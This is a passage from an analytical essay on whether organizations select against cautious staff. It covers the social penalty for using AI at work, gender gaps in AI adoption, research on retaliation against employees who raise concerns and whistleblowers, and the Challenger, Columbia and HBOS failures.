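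The other two experiments showed that the penalty depends on the judge and the task. When 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, those who didn't use AI favoured candidates who didn't use it, while frequent users favoured candidates who used it daily. Among 1,006 people who judged candidates for specific tasks, the penalty disappeared for digital work that suited AI, such as writing personalized emails. Reif told Dolan (2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*) that the participants were judging strangers, so an employee with a long reputation for hard work might be penalized less.

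*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) describes an experiment in which Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu had 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company review identical code. The researchers attributed the code to a man or a woman working with or without AI. The engineers rated the code about the same in every case. But they rated its author's competence at 6.18 on an 11-point scale when the author was said to have used AI, compared with 6.80 otherwise, a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations.

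| Comparison | Drop in competence rating when AI helped |
|---|---|
| All authors | 0.62 |
| Male authors | 0.41 |
| Female authors | 0.83 |
| All authors, rated by engineers who had not adopted AI | 0.90 |
| All authors, rated by engineers who had adopted AI | None detectable |
| Female authors, rated by men who had not adopted AI | 1.79 |

Other evidence on sex is mixed. Reif and colleagues found that the sex of the person judged made no difference, and in Almog's experiment men and women held back equally. But Fortune (2026) reported a test in which reviewers saw the same AI-assisted CV under the name Emily or James. They were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness and twice as likely to doubt her competence. One possible explanation is that people judge women more harshly for using AI where they already doubt women's ability, as they may in software engineering.

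### Has the penalty faded?

If mainly non-users impose the penalty, it should shrink as more people adopt AI. At the Chinese company, the penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI and 0.02 among those who had. Weighting these figures by the 41% adoption rate among the company's engineers gives an average of 0.28, close to the 0.31 that Gai and her colleagues measured. If 98% of reviewers used AI, the same calculation would give 0.03.

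Microsoft is close to that point. Of the 447 Microsoft engineers who took part in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 97.8% used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code in October and November 2025, with a sentence beside each piece stating whether its author had used AI. Competence ratings were 0.07 standard deviations lower when the author had used AI, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the results rule out a penalty as large as the one in China. Reviewers did rate the same code lower when its author had a junior title.

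Some reviewers may have missed the sentence about AI, which would have hidden a penalty. Butler and colleagues also kept the authors' sex ambiguous, so they can't say whether women are still penalized more. Their study compares different companies rather than one company at two times, so repeating the Chinese experiment at the same company would be a better test of whether attitudes there have changed.

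Widespread AI use hasn't removed the penalty everywhere. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that 94% of knowledge workers had used AI in the previous month. But people who evaluated identical work were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a high-visibility project if the colleague had disclosed using AI. In companies that celebrate AI, though, colleagues hardly ever saw users as lazier and rated them more efficient. The penalty therefore seems to depend on the employer's attitude as well as on how many people use AI.

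Even if the stigma disappears, cautious users may not benefit. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that as AI becomes standard, colleagues learn less from knowing who uses it, and that they also respond to what people produce with it. Judged by output, Ben's nine reports a week would still look better than Ana's six.

### Rewarded for using AI, penalized for admitting it

Formal rewards and informal penalties can coexist because different people control them. An employer may count log-ins when it decides on promotions, while colleagues decide whom to respect and recommend. Workers seem to feel both pressures. In November, Hale (2026) reported in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that employees were exaggerating how much AI had helped them. Four days later, Cawley (2026) reported in *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* that younger employees were concealing their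 use of it.

Suppose the insurer gives its analysts one point for each weekly report and two for regular AI use, which it checks in a log. In some teams, colleagues who know that an analyst uses AI think less of her, which lowers her score by two points. An analyst who avoids AI finishes five reports.

| Analyst | Team that looks down on AI use | Team where AI use is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, hiding his AI use from colleagues | 11 | 11 |
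| Ben, open about it | 9 | 11 |
| Ana, open about it | 6 | 8 |
| An analyst who avoids AI | 5 | 5 |

Where colleagues disapprove of AI use, heavy users who hide it do best. The penalty narrows the gap between the analyst who avoids AI and the open users, but it doesn't help her against Ben if he hides his use. It also hurts Ana, who thinks readers should know that AI drafted a report so that they can check it too. She is now penalized both for working slowly and for being honest. Readers may well agree with her about disclosure, but as *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* points out, disclosure reduces trust in the sender and makes her look less competent.

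Where AI use is normal, hiding it doesn't help Ben and may hurt him. The interviews in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) suggest that concealment deprives colleagues of shared knowledge about the tools. Some employers, such as Omnisend, also reward openness by considering how widely colleagues adopt an employee's methods. Ben is therefore probably best off using AI heavily and openly in a team that accepts it.

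Estimates of how many people hide their AI use differ. Atlassian found that nearly 80% of knowledge workers were entirely open about it with managers and peers, while TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* reports that nearly a third of AI users hide it from their employers. Being open may be riskier for beginners. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), which is about freelancers, cites research suggesting that people who think AI produced a piece of work judge novices more harshly than established professionals.

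A workplace that accepts AI use can still be difficult for someone with doubts about AI. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), a lecturer described keeping quiet about a failed experiment with AI because some colleagues "won't hear anything bad against it". An employer that celebrates AI to remove the stigma from using it may therefore make concerns harder to raise.

### Who uses AI less, and why?

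Women and older employees used AI less at the Chinese company. Çıtak reports that the company had installed the coding assistant on the computers of all 28,698 engineers, yet after a year only 31% of women and 43% of men had tried it. Engineers aged 32 or over were three to five percentage points less likely to have tried it than younger ones. Among users, the typical woman sent 222 prompts and the typical man 327.

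Fear of looking incompetent explains some of this. In a survey of 919 engineers, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty from their manager had adopted the tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. But most expected little penalty. Women averaged 1.96 on a seven-point scale and men 1.75, so this fear probably accounts for only a small part of the difference in their adoption.

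Some women use AI less because they are cautious. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told LeadDev that Gai and her colleagues seemed to assume adoption was good and to overlook engineers' legitimate reservations. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found that the gap between men's and women's use was especially large among people worried about AI's effects on society, particularly on mental health and the environment. Among young, digitally skilled people with strong concerns, the gap in personal use exceeded 45 percentage points. These worries are a form of caution about risk, but someone who avoids AI because of its energy use won't necessarily catch a wrong figure in a report.

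Seniority may matter for reasons unrelated to caution. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees and found that people with more autonomy and more varied work were more likely to use AI. Directors reported more of both than analysts did. A junior employee with a narrow job may have fewer uses for AI, or less freedom to try it.

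An employer that rewards AI use will disadvantage all these people, whatever their reasons. If the Chinese company had promoted only engineers who had tried its assistant, and had otherwise treated men and women equally, women's promotion rate would have been 31/43, or 72%, of men's. If half the pool had been women, 42% of those promoted would have been women. This is a larger disadvantage than the 0.9 ratio in the earlier examples, although some women would probably have tried the tool once promotion depended on it.

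Women may also get less credit than men for using AI. Lean In, an organization that campaigns for women at work, found that men were nearly 30% more likely than women to be praised for using it. At a company that penalizes staff for avoiding AI, a woman who uses it could still get less credit than a man would.

These differences make it harder to tell whether organizations select against caution. If light users of AI are rarely promoted, the cause could be their sex or age rather than their caution.

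## What happens to employees who raise concerns?

Usage policies don't track warnings, so what happens to employees who raise concerns depends mostly on how their managers react. Researchers studied such reactions long before offices adopted AI. Most of their work covers suggestions, complaints and reports of fraud, so it applies to warnings about AI only by analogy.

### Speaking up in ordinary work

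Employees who speak up more seem to advance more slowly, though not necessarily because they speak up. *What do proactive people do?* (Seibert, Kraimer and Crant, 2001) studied 180 full-time employees and their supervisors over two years. Employees who spoke up more had received smaller raises and fewer promotions, while those who innovated, understood workplace politics and managed their own careers had done better on both.

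The study measured voice, or speaking up, at the end of the two years and career progress over the same period, so some employees may have started complaining after being passed over. The statistical model also included innovation alongside voice. If an employee's suggestion became a successful product, any career benefit may have been attributed to innovation instead. The result for voice may therefore mostly reflect speaking up that produced nothing new.

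Ethan Burris's experiments give better evidence that managers react to speaking up itself. His 2012 paper, summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, used three studies to compare challenging voice, which tries to change accepted policies, with supportive voice, which defends them. In data from 281 restaurants, people who more often challenged policy got worse performance ratings. Burris then asked 45 business students and professionals to play the manager of an employee they only read about. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer than the supporter, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. Because the employee was fictional, unseen poor work can't explain the low ratings. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a bookstore's new music department, and leaders again gave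 challengers lower ratings.

Questioning a policy (challenging voice) differs from warning of harm (prohibitive voice). Employees can challenge a policy by proposing an improvement or use a warning to defend it, as these remarks by analysts at the insurer show.

| Remark | Proposal or warning | Challenge or support |
|---|---|---|
| "We'd save time if the system could read policy documents too." | Proposal (promotive) | Challenge |
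| "The system is putting wrong figures in our reports." | Warning (prohibitive) | Challenge |
| "If we drop the rule that two people sign large claims, we'll miss errors." | Warning (prohibitive) | Support |

When an employer has just introduced AI, almost anyone who objects to it is challenging the employer's policy. If the employer later requires analysts to check AI drafts, Ana can defend the requirement as existing policy, and Burris's results suggest that her manager would think better of her for it. Her caution could therefore harm her career before the requirement exists and help it afterwards.

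In *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017) found that employees who suggested improvements (promotive voice) tended to perform better at work, while those who warned of problems (prohibitive voice) tended to perform worse. The two forms combined had a moderate positive association with performance, but it was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for how well people did their main tasks and how much they helped out beyond them. The pooled results can't establish why people who warn have lower performance. Managers may resent warnings, weaker employees may issue more of them, or badly run departments may produce both poor results and more to warn about.

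Colleagues' opinions matter too, because people often become leaders informally before anyone promotes them. *The social consequences of voice* (McClean, Martin and colleagues, 2018) reports a field study with three rounds of measurement, followed by an experiment. People who proposed improvements gained status among their peers and were therefore more likely to emerge as leaders, while people who warned of problems did not. Men who proposed improvements gained the most.

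Employees who raise concerns can fall behind without being punished if colleagues who propose improvements are promoted more often. Suppose that in each round a company promotes 20% of its staff overall, 20% of those known for giving warnings, and 24% of those known for proposing improvements. The promotion rate for people known for warnings is then about 0.83 times the rate for people known for improvements. If the two groups started at equal size, people known for warnings would make up about 29% of those promoted from the two groups in all five of the first five rounds.

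A good relationship with the manager may not help. University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* describes research that observed both sides of the relationship. Employees who were close to their managers did not raise more concerns, and their managers were not more receptive to them, contrary to what the researchers expected. The article also cites earlier findings that pointing out a problem can threaten a manager's ego and lead to a lower evaluation.

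Some of those low evaluations may be fair, since employees can be wrong about risks and each warning takes up other people's time. If only one in twenty of an analyst's warnings matters, her manager has some reason to mark her down, unless that one prevents a very large loss. Researchers also disagree about whether speaking up harms careers overall. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, which examines managers' ratings and involuntary departures, notes that earlier work found both good and bad outcomes for employees who speak up.

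### Employees who exposed fraud

Whistleblowers report wrongdoing to someone who may be able to stop it, inside or outside the organization. The best-known figure on what happens to them comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007; journal version 2010). The paper covers frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 27 of these frauds, and stayed anonymous in 37% of those cases. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Many said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said his client would never work in corporate America again.

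The 82% figure is based on only 17 people. Even if they had been a random sample of whistleblowers, the true figure could plausibly be between about 57% and 96%. The 82% figure also depends partly on the whistleblowers' own accounts. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), a consultancy, quotes a draft of the paper in which the employees "alleged" these outcomes.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a much larger group: 897 employees who complained internally before suing under the US False Claims Act. The Act lets a person who sues a company for defrauding the government collect part of the money recovered. The researchers read the lawsuits, in which the employees described how their employers had reacted to their complaints.

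| What the employee reported | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employer ignored the concern | 60% |
| Employer tried to cover up the problem | 10% |
| Employer opened an internal investigation | 6% |
| Employer fired the employee | 37% |
| Employee quit | 7% |
| Harassment | 16% |
| Threats | 10% |
| Demotion | 6% |
| No retaliation | 20% |

About 44% of these employees left, nearly all because their employer fired them. If cautious staff left ordinary companies at a similar rate after raising a concern, those companies would be selecting very strongly against people who raise concerns. But these employees had accused their employers of fraud and gone to court, which few people with doubts about an AI system will do.

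The whistleblowers' later careers were less bleak than the Xerox lawyer's remark suggests. Dey and colleagues found online career profiles for 89 of them, who had spent an average of 1.1 years between jobs. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%. Another 21% became self-employed, and the remaining profiles had too little information to tell. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile, so these figures could be too favourable.

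Most of these whistleblowers therefore found work again, but their old employers still lost them. 35% also changed industries, though some would have done so anyway. If analysts who warn about AI systems follow the same pattern, insurers could become less cautious while the overall economy employs as many cautious people as before.

### What surveys of employees find

Surveys find much less retaliation. *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) describes a 1980 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears appeals from federal employees. Among employees who had reported illegal or wasteful activity and had been identified as the source, 55% believed that nothing had happened to them as a result, and about 11% said they had received credit. Later surveys found more perceived retaliation. In both 1992 and 2010, about a third of those who thought they had been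 identified perceived threats or acts of reprisal, according to MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011).

The rate was lower among American employees generally. CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012) cites the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, in which 22% of employees who had reported wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation, up from about 15% two years earlier.

In *Whistle-Blowing*, Janet Near and Marcia Miceli (1996), who have studied whistleblowers since the 1980s, reviewed research on whether whistleblowers are "crackpots" and whether most of them suffer for what they do. They think this popular picture is partly a myth, and they concluded that retaliation is far from universal.

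Retaliation may also fall more heavily on some people than others. Near, Miceli and two colleagues studied military and civilian employees at a large American base in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (2008). According to its publisher, INFORMS, 3,288 of the base's 9,900 employees responded, and women perceived more retaliation than men did. Since women also tend to use AI less, a researcher could mistake the effects of sex for those of caution here too.

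### Why the rates differ so much

Researchers and journalists are much more likely to hear about employees who suffer retaliation than about those who don't. Someone whose manager thanks her and fixes the problem has no reason to sue and is unlikely to come to a reporter's attention. Near told Management Issues, in *Understanding whistle-blowers*, that most whistleblowers report internally first and that 80% of them stop there. Research that starts from court cases or press reports therefore misses most people who raise concerns. A study supported by Britain's Economic and Social Research Council interviewed 58 whistleblowers between 2016 and 2018 and described many who had no income and little hope of working in their field again. These interviews show how severe the consequences can be, but they can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

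A short calculation shows how large this effect would have to be. Let r be the true rate of retaliation among people who report wrongdoing, and let k be how many times likelier someone is to become publicly known if she suffers retaliation:

rate among known cases = (r × k) / (r × k + 1 − r)

If the true rate is 22%, as in the 2011 survey, the rate among known cases reaches 82% when k is about 16. If the true rate is a third, k only has to be about 9. Those values are high but not absurd, since few people outside a company hear about a complaint that went well. Publicity also may not explain the whole gap. Exposing a fraud worth hundreds of millions of dollars threatens executives' jobs and freedom, which gives them more reason to retaliate than a supervisor who hears about padded expenses.

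Surveys have the opposite bias, because they usually reach only current employees. They miss more victims when retaliation is worse, because more of those victims leave. Suppose 100 employees raise concerns, 30 suffer retaliation, and half of those 30 leave before the next survey. If everyone else stays, 15 of the remaining 85 will report retaliation, or 18%, when the true figure is 30%.

Self-reports can also err in either direction. An employee may blame a complaint for a poor rating she would have received anyway, or never learn that her manager left her off a promotion list because of it. Some people also decide whether to speak up by judging how their employer will react. As Dyck and colleagues point out, those who do speak up presumably expect to gain more than they lose, so their experience understates how badly the average employee would fare. A low rate of retaliation may mean that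 managers are tolerant, or that only people in safe positions say anything.

### What a fair comparison would look like

Comparing employees who raise concerns with those who don't can suggest a penalty where none exists. Suppose 1,000 analysts at a large insurer learn of a fault in an AI system, and 200 report it. Among those who report it, 50 already had high performance ratings and 150 had low ones. Among the 800 who don't, 500 had high ratings and 300 had low ones. The company then promotes 20% of the highly rated analysts and 4% of the others, whether or not they reported the fault. As a result, 8% of those who reported it are promoted, compared with 14% of those who didn't, because a smaller share of the first group had high ratings.

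| Group | Promoted from high ratings | Promoted from low ratings | Promotion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 who reported the fault | 10 of 50 | 6 of 150 | 8% |
| 800 who stayed silent | 100 of 500 | 12 of 300 | 14% |

Analysts who reported the fault were promoted at 57% of the rate of those who didn't, although nobody penalized them for reporting it. To test whether reporting affected promotion, a researcher would have to compare analysts who had similar ratings before the fault appeared. But if the low ratings were themselves punishment for earlier warnings, this comparison would hide a real penalty, so the researcher would need ratings from before each analyst first raised any concern.

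Employees who raise concerns should be compared with people who knew about the same problem and kept quiet. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) compared people who reported wrongdoing with people who saw it and didn't, using questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organizations. Employees were more likely to report wrongdoing when it was serious or when they had convincing evidence. Those are also the cases that could embarrass an employer most, so a fair comparison has to match the seriousness of the problem as well as the people.

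Dyck and colleagues compared outside auditors who exposed a client's fraud with auditors of fraudulent companies who did not. Half of those who exposed the fraud lost the account within about a year. About 15% of the others lost theirs. Both groups had fraudulent clients, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the scandal alone, although some of the silent auditors may not have known about the fraud. Journalists who exposed fraud tended to have better careers afterwards than colleagues in similar posts. A newspaper gains readers by exposing a scandal at another company, whereas an auditor depends on that company for fees.

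Dey and colleagues matched 86 whistleblowers with coworkers of similar age, and usually the same sex, who had held similar jobs at the same company. They estimated each person's income from the typical income in their neighbourhood. Over the following one, five and ten years, the whistleblowers' incomes were about 7% to 9% lower than if they had kept pace with the coworkers' incomes, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The whistleblowers also had more trouble with debts than the coworkers, mainly in the first year, but did not have more bankruptcies or divorces.

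Dey and colleagues acknowledge that the coworkers may not have known about the fraud and may have had different personalities. Neighbourhood income is also a rough measure, since people who take a pay cut don't always move. Still, a lasting loss of 7% to 9% is more believable than either ruin or no harm. The average whistleblower in these cases could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover the loss for more than 20 years. An analyst who tells her manager that AI drafts contain errors can't expect any reward.

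### How one punished colleague can silence many

Most employees with a concern don't raise it, so they never find out how their employer would treat them. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000) argued that silence can become a property of a whole organization. In their account, it begins with managers who fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers tend to make decisions themselves and set up few ways for staff to report problems. Employees discuss what they see and come to share a belief that speaking up is useless, dangerous or both. A newcomer can pick up this belief from colleagues without ever having tried to speak up.

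Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees about what they kept from their bosses, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue that mattered to them. They most often said they feared that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, which would damage relationships they valued. A firm could therefore follow a strict rule against retaliation and still have employees who stay silent. Because the study covered only 40 people, it is better evidence of why employees stay silent than of how many do.

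A simple model shows how a single incident can have a large effect. An employee speaks up if:

chance that speaking helps × value of fixing the problem > chance of punishment × harm from punishment

Suppose Ana notices a recurring error in the AI system's drafts. She values a fix at 100 and thinks there is a 10% chance that her manager will act, so speaking up is worth 10 to her. Punishment would be a loss of 200 to her, but she thinks the chance is only 3%, so the expected harm is 6 and she speaks up. Then her colleague Dev loses a promotion after criticizing the system. If Ana now thinks the chance of punishment is 8%, the expected harm rises to 16 and she keeps her next concern to herself. She would also stay silent if she still put the chance of punishment at 3% but had lost faith in her manager. With a 5% chance that her manager would act, speaking up would be worth only 5, less than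 the expected harm of 6.

Ana may be wrong about why Dev lost the promotion, but her belief is enough to keep her quiet, and managers seldom explain their promotion decisions to everyone. If 12 people in a department were willing to criticize the system, and Ana and eight others now keep quiet, only three critics remain even though no employees have left, and someone studying the department's personnel records would find only one disappointed candidate.

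This kind of silence can end faster than lost staff can be replaced, because the employees with doubts still work there. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees hold back because they fear their employers and doubt that regulators will investigate. They found that employees sent more tips to OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, after it issued press releases, especially when a release mentioned its whistleblowing programme. The extra tips led to more inspections and fewer injuries. Presumably, at least some of these employees already knew about hazards and needed a reason to think that reporting them would help.

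*When is silence golden?* (2022), a meta-analysis of 168 samples covering 63,134 employees, linked employees' silence to how their leaders behave, their own dispositions and how they see their jobs. A new manager could end any silence that comes from leaders' behavior, but to the extent that silence comes from disposition, an employer that keeps hiring and promoting quieter people will increase it through selection.

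### Psychological safety and AI at a consulting firm

Psychological safety is an employee's belief that she can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without suffering for it. In *Safety First*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm to examine whether psychological safety affects how people use AI. Of these employees, 56% used AI tools in their regular work. The survey measured psychological safety with eleven statements, including "I won't receive criticism if I admit to an error or mistake."

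Employees who felt more psychologically safe were more likely to use AI. Each additional point on the safety scale was associated with 30% higher odds of using it. Most people's scores were close together, so the practical difference was modest. An employee one standard deviation above the average would have had roughly a 60% chance of using AI, compared with 56% for an average employee. Among people who already used AI, psychological safety did not predict how often they used it or how long they had been using it.

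Some people who avoid AI may therefore fear looking incompetent while they learn, rather than doubt its output. A usage log would not distinguish them from Nora. An employer that wants more people to try AI also has a reason to make it safer to make mistakes and ask questions, which should help people who raise concerns too. One of the eleven statements was about whether team members raise concerns over plans and decisions.

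The survey covered one firm at one time, so psychological safety may not be what led people to try AI. Confident people may both feel safe and like new tools. Employees who fear criticism may also hesitate to admit it in a workplace survey. Junior staff reported feeling about as safe as directors did, but someone who feels safe enough to try a tool may not feel safe enough to tell a director that it doesn't work. Reich and colleagues measured whether people had adopted AI, not whether they had warned anyone about it.

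The insurer could also use the planted errors, which would test how well its analysts check AI drafts, to measure how often analysts correct an error without reporting it. Suppose it puts the same error in drafts for 50 analysts, and 40 of them correct it. If 35 of the 40 also tell their manager that the system makes this mistake, silence is a small problem. If only five do, the other 35 have fixed their own reports but left their colleagues' at risk. The insurer could then ask the 35 why they said nothing, and repeat the test after managers had publicly thanked someone for a warning. It would still need to count who leaves, because analysts who kept quiet might speak up next time, but those who have resigned no longer can.

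## Has the loss of cautious staff contributed to failures in other industries?

After a disaster, investigators often find that someone inside the organization had seen the danger. Selection may have contributed to the failure if the organization had already dismissed its cautious staff or passed them over, but not if they were still there and had either kept quiet or objected and been overruled. Official inquiries into the American space agency NASA, the British bank HBOS and the aircraft maker Boeing contain enough detail to examine what happened to cautious staff at each.

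### Challenger: engineers who objected and lost

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at the company that made its solid rocket boosters had advised against launching in the unprecedented cold that was forecast for the morning. NASA launched anyway, and many people concluded that its managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to stay on schedule.

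The sociologist Diane Vaughan first suspected that the Challenger disaster was the work of "amoral, calculating managers", as she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after reading NASA's records. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), which summarizes her 1996 book on the launch, she explains that the actions a presidential commission had condemned as rule violations actually followed the rules. She called the disaster a mistake, not misconduct.

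Vaughan traced the mistake back almost ten years, through a process she named the normalization of deviance. The shuttle was a new design and had to be reusable, so engineers expected it to come back with some damage. The boosters came back undamaged from most flights. When they were damaged, the engineers and managers responsible for them first treated the damage as an increased risk. They then ran tests, found a cause that seemed specific to that flight, fixed it, and classified the risk as acceptable. They used that decision as the standard for judging the next incident.

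Small steps of this kind can add up. If a team each time accepts damage 20% worse than the worst it has accepted before, after ten steps it will accept damage about six times as bad as at the start (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). This can happen without anyone leaving the team or making an obviously reckless decision. An insurer's analysts could come to tolerate more and more errors in AI drafts in the same way.

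Production pressure was also part of Vaughan's explanation. Congress had backed the program on the promise that frequent commercial flights would pay for much of it, and concern about cost and schedule discouraged the team from grounding the shuttle for lengthy tests. Following every procedure reassured the team that its assessments were sound. Senior managers, who were responsible for a machine with 60 million parts, relied on what the team told them.

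The night before the Challenger launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by phone. NASA managers found errors in the engineers' hastily prepared charts and challenged them harshly. The contractor's staff then left the line to confer, and its managers overruled their engineers and recommended launching. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected. Others had relevant information but said nothing, out of deference or because they hadn't worked on the boosters recently. All but one of the contractor's engineers expected further damage rather than catastrophe. The one who feared catastrophe kept silent because NASA's norms limited who could speak in such discussions.

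In the Challenger case, then, cautious people were present but were overruled or stayed silent. The people who accepted the damage had also adapted to it, since they had once regarded it as a warning themselves. Vaughan argues that punishing the managers responsible would not have been enough, because their replacements would have faced the same pressures. If she is right, caution at NASA depended more on the situation than on the person, and the hypothesis would fail there because it requires a person's caution to be reasonably stable.

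Her account explains the launch without assuming that NASA favored less cautious engineers. But she reconstructed how people made decisions, not whose careers prospered, so NASA could also have been promoting them during those years. She also cites Peter Grabosky's study of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed signs that anyone had carefully weighed the costs and benefits. Organizations may knowingly gamble less often than it appears after a disaster.

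### Columbia: safety staff without independence

Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle and another crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam strikes, like booster damage, had become familiar to NASA. While the crew was still in orbit, NASA sent them a message about the foam, quoted in Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia*, saying "We have seen this same phenomenon on several other flights" and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

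NASA had many safety staff before the Columbia accident, but counting them would have greatly overstated how cautious the agency was. NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this was not how NASA worked. The shuttle programme's safety staff had failed to assess anomalies properly and had often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had the tools to investigate further. The board concluded that NASA had no truly independent safety programme.

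The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that NASA had never fixed the organizational causes of the Challenger disaster. This fits Vaughan's prediction that new people in the same positions would make similar mistakes, but it does not rule out selection, because Schneider's theory would also predict similar mistakes if NASA had kept attracting and promoting the same kind of people. The board recommended changing the organization itself and warned that people inside NASA would resist.

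### HBOS: a risk manager who lost his job

The closest case to selection against cautious staff comes from banking. HBOS, formed by the 2001 merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, lent aggressively until it failed in October 2008. Lloyds took it over with the help of public money.

In *Paul Moore's memo in full* (2009), written for a parliamentary committee, Paul Moore explained that as HBOS's head of group regulatory risk he was responsible for checking that the bank's executives complied with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. He says he warned that HBOS was "going too fast", and that its aggressive sales and lending put customers and financial stability at risk. He lost his post at the end of 2004.

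Moore and James Crosby, the chief executive at the time, have disagreed about why Moore lost his job at HBOS. Moore told The Herald that Crosby fired him in person after he presented critical research to the board and its audit committee. Crosby described Moore's departure as a redundancy. Moore replied that the regulator required every bank to have someone in his role, so HBOS could not have made it redundant. According to The Independent's *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years*, Moore was dismissed in a restructuring that coincided with the departure of his boss, the finance director.

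The accounting firm KPMG reviewed Moore's allegations and reported in April 2005. According to *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*, it found "no evidence" that he had lost his job for doing it too well. That article says the FSA commissioned the review, but other accounts say HBOS did. KPMG was HBOS's auditor, so it was reviewing its own client. Moore accused the FSA of relying too heavily on KPMG's report, which the FSA denied. Whether HBOS punished Moore for his warnings therefore remains disputed.

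There is less dispute about who came next. In January 2005 HBOS created the post of group risk director and gave it to Jo Dawson. Neither she nor her successor, Dan Watkins, had worked in risk management before, according to *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which replaced the FSA. The third director, Peter Hickman, had little experience of credit risk, which is the risk that borrowers won't repay. None of the three stayed longer than 18 months, so HBOS moved them out of the job at about the time they had learned it.

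An inexperienced risk director can still be cautious. Dawson told the regulators that the board would have benefited from more discussion, and that her team was not invited to the meetings where the chief executive and finance director challenged each division's plans. But Parliament's banking commission, quoted in Bright Law's *Case study*, found that the risk directors knew "their hopes for career progression lay elsewhere in the bank". A director who expects to work for the head of a lending division in a year has a reason not to obstruct that division.

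HBOS also left risk management out of the ten qualities it used to appraise its executives. The list, headed "HBOS DNA" and reproduced by the FCA and PRA, includes courage, pace, being "radical" and conveying "a real sense of heroic optimism", as well as integrity and a willingness to challenge. An employer that rated its executives by this list could easily have promoted the optimists among them, although the regulators did not compare the careers of people who scored differently.

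In 2013 the parliamentary commission concluded that the weakness of HBOS's central risk function was "a matter of design, not accident". UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management and the Board"* (2013) reports that the commission held Crosby, his successor Andy Hornby and the chairman, Lord Stevenson, responsible. The commission did not blame the collapse on the loss of one manager.

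Keeping Moore would probably not have saved the bank. Most of its losses came from three divisions between 2008 and 2011.

| Division | Losses |
|---|---|
| Corporate | About £25 billion on loans |
| International | £14.5 billion in Australia and Ireland alone |
| Treasury | £7.2 billion |

Moore handled regulatory compliance and did not decide which property developers could repay a loan. The FSA itself had identified some of the main dangers by 2004 but failed to follow them up. If Moore had stayed, he would still have faced a chief executive, a board and divisions committed to growth.

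George Mitchell, who was closer to the largest losses as head of the corporate division, also left, in 2005. He told the FCA and PRA that he resigned because he thought Hornby lacked the experience to run a major bank. This resembles the exits that Hirschman described. Mitchell said he had raised this concern with the chairman, but the regulators found no record of it from the time. The division had also grown rapidly under him, so it is far from clear that HBOS lost a cautious lender when he resigned.

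After HBOS collapsed, it too still had cautious staff who gave warnings. In December 2008 the corporate division's risk staff forecast that bad loans would cost it £4.5 billion that year, or £6.4 billion in the worst case. Senior managers chose the lower figure, and nobody gave the board the range. The finance director told the FSA that the risk staff were overwhelmed and that their worst case was closer to guesswork. After further discussions with KPMG, the bank added £1.9 billion to the figure it had first proposed. A less optimistic bank might have listened to its risk staff sooner.

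### Did banks with stronger risk managers do better?

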